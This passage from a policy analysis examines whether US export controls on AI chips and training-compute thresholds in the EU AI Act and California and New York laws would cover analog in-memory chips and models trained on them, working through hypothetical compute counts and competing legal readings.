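The 2023 entry covers chips "having one or more digital processing units" with a high enough TPP or performance density. It no longer has the separate line for analog units, with its factor of 8. But its list of examples still includes "in-memory processors", which could include analog ones.

A chip as dense as HERMES but with an area of 800 mm² would perform about 350 TOPS. At 8 bits, its score would be 2,800 and its performance density 3.5. If its digital circuits did one operation for every 325 in the analog arrays, as in IBM's speech system, and were just fast enough to keep up, they would perform about 1.1 TOPS, for a score of 17 at 16 bits.

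| Rule | Score | Licence needed for China under 3A090? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,800 | No, because the limit is 4,800 |
| 2023, if the arrays count | 2,800 | Yes, as a data-centre chip in the lower tier |
| 2023, if only digital circuits count | 17 | No |

(In the second case, the 2023 rule let an exporter notify the bureau before shipping instead of applying for a licence. The bureau then had 25 days to object.)

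The arrays arguably count towards TPP. An analog chip can easily have "one or more digital processing units", since engineers use the phrase "digital processing unit" for circuits that most analog AI chips need. IBM Research describes small digital processing units beside each array of its analog chip and a larger one in the middle. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Precision-Optimized Fixed-Point Near-Memory Digital Processing Unit for Analog IMC* summarises work by IBM and ETH Zurich on these circuits, which correct for mismatches and faulty behaviour in the memory devices. The definition of TPP then adds up the performance of "all processing units" on the chip, without limiting these to digital ones.

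The argument against applying the performance limits to analog arrays is that the limits cover digital processing units, and an array that multiplies with currents isn't one. The list of examples includes in-memory processors, but some of those are entirely digital, so the list doesn't settle whether analog ones count. Bit length is also hard to define for analog arrays. IBM's arrays receive 8-bit inputs, which gives a usable number, but an array fed directly by an analog sensor has no bit length.

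The narrower reading seems to fit the wording slightly better, but either could be wrong. The bureau doesn't appear to have published guidance on which one applies to analog arrays, and there is little public analysis of how these rules apply to analog or photonic chips.

General-purpose processors (CPUs) are not on the list of examples, and CSET thinks the bureau probably didn't intend to control them. But some CPUs now have circuits for matrix multiplication, and any CPU that exceeds the limits needs a licence anyway. CSET examined over 900 AI chip products and identified three Tachyum CPUs and a Tesla chip that may need a full licence, and 13 Intel CPUs that may need only advance notice. It asked the bureau to clarify whether exporters should use a CPU's normal or boosted clock speed. Analog chips such as HERMES present a similar choice, between a fast mode and a more accurate one.

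Two related entries include analog hardware more clearly. Entry 4A090 covers complete computers, explicitly including analog ones, but only if they contain a chip that meets the limits in 3A090.a. Entry 3A991.p sets a much lower limit of 8 TOPS, and its definition isn't confined to digital units. HERMES reaches almost eight times that limit. But the limit belongs to a separate control, which in 2022 applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea.

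The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprinted 3A090 with the same references to digital processing units and in-memory processors. By then, chip factories had to presume that advanced logic chips belonged in the upper tier. An approved or authorised designer could overcome this presumption by certifying the chip's TPP and performance density. To do so, an analog designer would have to decide whether to include the arrays. Another route doesn't require that decision, because it relies on the finished chip having fewer than 30 billion transistors.

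### Optical and neural computers

An older entry, 4A004, covers some unusual computers without counting operations. Two of the three kinds it lists could include analog machines. "Optical computers" use light to represent data and have logic elements "based on directly coupled optical devices". "Neural computers" imitate neurons and can change the weights and number of their connections in response to earlier data.

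The entry has no performance threshold, so even a machine as small as Microsoft's optical computer could fall under it. But electronics process that machine's signals between optical passes, so it is debatable whether its optical devices are directly coupled.

The neural definition seems to fit chips that learn more closely than it fits chips that only run finished models. Engineers choose the weights in HERMES in advance, and those weights stay the same while the chip processes an input. A chip that adjusted its own connections as it received data would fit the definition more clearly.

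In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a category for computers of these kinds that also meet the limits for advanced AI hardware. A fast optical computer could therefore face stricter controls, but only if it met those limits. Determining whether it does again raises the problem of how to count its operations.

Another entry, 4A994.k, covers hybrid computers whose analog-to-digital converters have at least 32 channels, a resolution of 14 bits plus a sign bit, and a rate of 200,000 conversions a second. The 8-bit converters common in AI arrays would fall well short of that resolution. A future rule for AI chips could use converter resolution in place of the fixed factor of 8, but resolution is only an upper bound on precision, since noise can leave an 8-bit converter with four useful bits.

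### The memory-bandwidth limit of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export chips to China, if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. (DRAM is the working memory that holds a model's weights in most AI systems.) NVIDIA's H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s.

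The second limit accounts for a difference that TPP does not measure. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 can generate text faster because its memory is faster.

DRAM bandwidth is much less informative for an analog in-memory chip. In its fastest mode, HERMES uses each of its 4.2 million weights about 7.5 million times a second. If each weight carries four useful bits, a digital chip would have to read about 15,800 GB/s from DRAM to do the same, more than twice the limit. But HERMES multiplies by the weights where they are stored, so its use of them adds nothing to its DRAM bandwidth.

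That doesn't make HERMES comparable to the H200, which can hold tens of billions of weights. A regulator would need to consider how many weights an analog chip can store as well as how quickly it can use them. The 2026 rule requires exporters to report the capacity of DRAM packaged with the chip, but that figure also excludes weights stored in an analog array.

The rule does create a way to check such properties. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chip's technical capabilities, which it may do by testing a sample. For digital chips, this includes checking that TPP and memory bandwidth don't exceed what the exporter declared. A laboratory could also run a standard model on an analog chip and find the digital precision that gives the same score. A regulator could then use that precision to calculate the 700-TOPS chip's TPP instead of assuming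 8 bits.

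## What would training-compute laws do with a model trained on analog hardware?

Several laws place extra duties on developers whose AI models took more than a set number of operations to train, and most of these laws specify floating-point or integer operations. An analog array performs neither in the ordinary sense. Suppose a developer trained a model on analog arrays in a run that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs on digital chips. The model would probably fall under the EU AI Act's strictest rules for AI models, although the Act's definition of a FLOP leaves room for argument. It would be below the American thresholds, which are mostly 10²⁶. Nobody is close to training a model that large on analog hardware, and developers already have easier ways to lower their operation counts.

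### The wording of the thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "computational operations", and gave integer and floating-point operations only as examples. Amendments in 2026 replaced this with a definition modelled on California's. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

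California's wording comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A week before that, the United States had introduced export licences for the weights of the most advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set the threshold at 10²⁶ "operations", meaning the mathematical operations used in training, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". In May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the government announced that it would rescind the rule. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws,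 marks it as defunct.

### A training run without floating-point numbers

To make the example concrete, suppose the model has 500 billion parameters, all of which it uses for every token, and learns from 10 trillion tokens. The 6*ND* rule gives

$$C = 6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 3 \times 10^{25}$$

The table also includes a run ten times as large, because the smaller one is below the American thresholds on any reading.

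| Law | Threshold | Operations it counts | Analog run equivalent to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs | Analog run equivalent to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Floating-point | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point | Not covered | Probably covered |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Integer or floating-point | Not covered | Probably covered |
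| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Integer or floating-point | Not covered, unless trained mainly on biological data | Probably covered |
| 2025 model-weight rule (defunct) | 10²⁶ | Mathematical operations on any hardware | Not covered | Covered, unless an exemption applied |

On a literal reading of the EU's definition, the analog arrays add nothing to the count of floating-point operations. Article 3, as the European Commission publishes it, describes floating-point numbers as typically represented on computers by an integer and an exponent, and an electric current has neither. The same reading would exempt a model trained with integer arithmetic on digital chips, which lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended.

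A broader reading treats the FLOP as a unit of measurement. Article 51, which sets the threshold, refers to an amount of computation "measured in floating point operations". American regulators rate electric cars in miles per gallon although the cars burn no petrol, and the Commission could likewise measure an analog run by its digital equivalent. The act's introductory text supports this reading because it includes in the total computation used across activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities. EU courts consider a law's purpose as well as its words, so they would probably adopt the broader reading, though no court has decided the question.

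The literal reading might not help the developer much. In the analog training designs that Wu and colleagues simulated, digital circuits calculate the weight changes, which is a third of the usual arithmetic. For this model, that third is exactly 10²⁵ operations, and the threshold applies only to totals above 10²⁵. If those circuits used floating-point numbers, almost any further digital work, such as attention, would put the model over the threshold.

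The word "integer" makes California's definition easier to apply. IBM's arrays take in 8-bit integers, and converters turn the results back into digital numbers, so the computation in between resembles integer multiplication. But the weights are conductances, and an array connected directly to an analog sensor might not handle any integers. New York's original wording would have avoided this problem by treating integer and floating-point operations only as examples.

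The model-weight rule is the clearest of the five. Its example is a layer with *N* weights, which needs *N* multiply-accumulates per forward pass, "or (assuming floating point arithmetic) 2N FLOP", and a derivation of the 6*ND* formula follows. Its only ambiguity is whether a multiply-accumulate still counts as two operations when the arithmetic isn't floating-point. If it counts as one, the total for the 3 × 10²⁵ run falls to 1.5 × 10²⁵.

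### The Commission's two counting methods

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on estimating training compute. In it, the European Commission (2025) lets developers use any method that they judge accurate to within 30%, if they document their assumptions. It describes two methods, which Epoch AI also uses. The first starts from the hardware:

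$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the training time in seconds, *H* the peak throughput of each chip in FLOP/s and *U* the average utilisation.

The second method starts from the model's architecture, and for many language models it comes down to the 6*ND* rule.

Suppose the developer trains the hypothetical model on 100,000 analog chips, each rated at 350 TOPS, for 25 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip also has digital circuits that perform 1.1 TOPS, the same ratio of digital to analog operations as in IBM's speech system.

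| Method | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Hardware, using the arrays' peak | 3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Hardware, using only the digital circuits' peak | 9.5 × 10²² | No |

The hardware method requires *H* in FLOP/s, and the guidelines give no way to convert an analog chip's TOPS into that unit. They allow "other hardware units" besides GPUs, but that could mean only other digital chips. The results differ by a factor of more than 300, which is far too large for the 30% margin to cover.

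The architecture method works better because it needs no information about the chips. It still assumes that analog operations count toward the total, and its standard formula assumes training consists of forward and backward passes. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm has no backward pass, so a developer using it would need a different formula. A machine that learns by letting its currents settle might not have a clear number of operations.

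Even for digital chips, the hardware method needs an accurate utilisation figure. The annex assumes 50% for a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100s, which gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. The architecture method would give that total only if the model had trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex, so actual utilisation was probably far below 50%. Developers of analog hardware would have even less evidence for an estimate, since nobody has run large training jobs on it.

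### Precision and synthetic data

The European Commission says all operations count equally, whatever their floating-point precision. A 4-bit operation therefore counts as much as a 16-bit one, but only a quarter as much under the US measure for chips.

If the same principle extends to analog operations, developers could not count fewer operations to adjust for noise. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ analog operations, each half as useful as a digital one. The model would be only as good as one trained with 7.5 × 10²⁴ digital FLOPs, which is below the threshold. It would still face the stricter rules, because the guidelines count operations performed, and that number is above the threshold.

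Developers must also count the operations used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the operations for all 100 count. The guidelines exclude failed experiments, safety tests, calculations repeated to save memory, and the training of a larger parent model used in distillation.

The American model-weight rule treated synthetic data more strictly. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data. If that other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count its training operations too.

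For example, suppose a fifth of the hypothetical model's training data comes from a secret digital model that took 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train. Under the US rule, the total is at least 1.05 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. If each analog multiply-accumulate counted as one operation instead of two, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁵ plus a little for generating the data, which could fall below the threshold. The EU guidelines count the compute used to generate the data, but not the compute used to train the secret model.

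None of these counting rules seem to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but it describes the 2025 threshold, and the European Commission dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. The July 2026 amendments postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems but, according to the National Law Review, didn't change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models.

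The EU may change its compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal note that listed a review of the threshold as a 2026 priority. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models the rules cover, but it would not settle which operations count toward it.

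### Powers that don't depend on the count

The EU can classify a model as posing systemic risk without counting its training operations. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption, which a developer may contest, and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations* mentions the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The act also lists benchmark results and the number of users.

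The hypothetical model has 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens on any hardware, and the Commission could test it as easily as a digital one. The act also allows regulators to infer training compute from a run's estimated cost, duration or energy use, but energy use would be misleading here. If the analog run used a tenth of the energy of a digital run, a regulator who assumed digital chips would estimate 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and place the model well below the threshold.

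A similar safeguard applies earlier, when regulators decide whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission treats training compute above 10²³ FLOPs, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that it is. On the narrowest count above, the analog model would fall below that figure. But the legal definition in Article 3 refers to the model's generality and its ability to perform many different tasks, and doesn't specify a number of operations. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission's description of training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

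The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Under the guidelines, the maximum is the higher of the two.

California has no equivalent to designation. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, but those developers must also meet the operation count. If a court decided that analog operations were neither integer nor floating-point, a very capable analog model could fall outside the law altogether. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

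The Commission can use its discretion to designate a model only after it learns that the model exists, and designation takes time. A developer who believes that analog operations don't count may not notify the Commission, even if the law requires it. The internal note reported by LexisNexis also gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, which would matter more for an analog model.

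### The case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, mainly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models often outperform older, larger ones. Developers can also improve a model through better data, distillation or more computation when the model is used, and a training-compute total leaves out much of this.

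She recommended replacing fixed thresholds with ones that move as the field changes, and combining compute with other measures of risk. The model-weight rule included a moving threshold. It exempted any model trained with fewer operations than developers would need to match the best openly published one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Both this rule and a threshold that covered, say, the top few percent of models by compute would still need a common unit for analog and digital runs, whereas a risk index that relies mostly on tests would not.

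Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure but defend it as a first filter. They argue that crossing a threshold should prompt a closer look at what the model can do, and that regulators should use that evidence to decide on specific precautions. A false alarm then means some testing and paperwork for the developer. This answers much of Hooker's criticism about the filter catching too many models.

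This answer is weaker when the filter misses a dangerous model, because then nobody takes the closer look. If analog operations didn't count, analog hardware would mostly cause such misses. It would also weaken Heim and Koessler's argument that compute is hard to game, because a developer could move the same training to uncounted hardware and get an equally capable model with fewer counted FLOPs.

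### How urgent the analog gap is

No developer can train the hypothetical model on analog hardware today. It has about 2.4 million times as many weights as the largest network that anyone appears to have trained in physical analog memory. Building the hardware for such a model would cost far more than complying with the law.

Distillation is a more practical way to lower the count. A developer in the EU can train a very large model for internal use, use it to teach a smaller one, and leave the large model's training compute out of the smaller one's total. The compute used to generate synthetic data can also be left out if the data are published. These exclusions are practical, since developers often can't find out how much compute went into another company's model or a public data set. But they already affect counts for digital models, and regulators should probably deal with them before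 analog training.

If a developer trains a model digitally and later adapts it to run on analog arrays, the original training FLOPs still count, so running finished models on analog chips doesn't create a gap in the laws' coverage.

Reinforcement learning may cause the first real problem, because a developer could generate the model's attempts at each task on analog chips and update its weights on digital ones. Suppose the digital work takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and the attempts take 4 × 10²⁴ analog operations. The model's training compute exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs only if the analog operations count, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵.

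The Commission could settle this case by adding a sentence to its guidelines, which it has promised to review as technology develops. It could tell developers to count the operations in a model's architecture, whatever hardware performs them, as the American rule did. For a machine with no clear number of operations, the Commission would have to rely on tests of the finished model.
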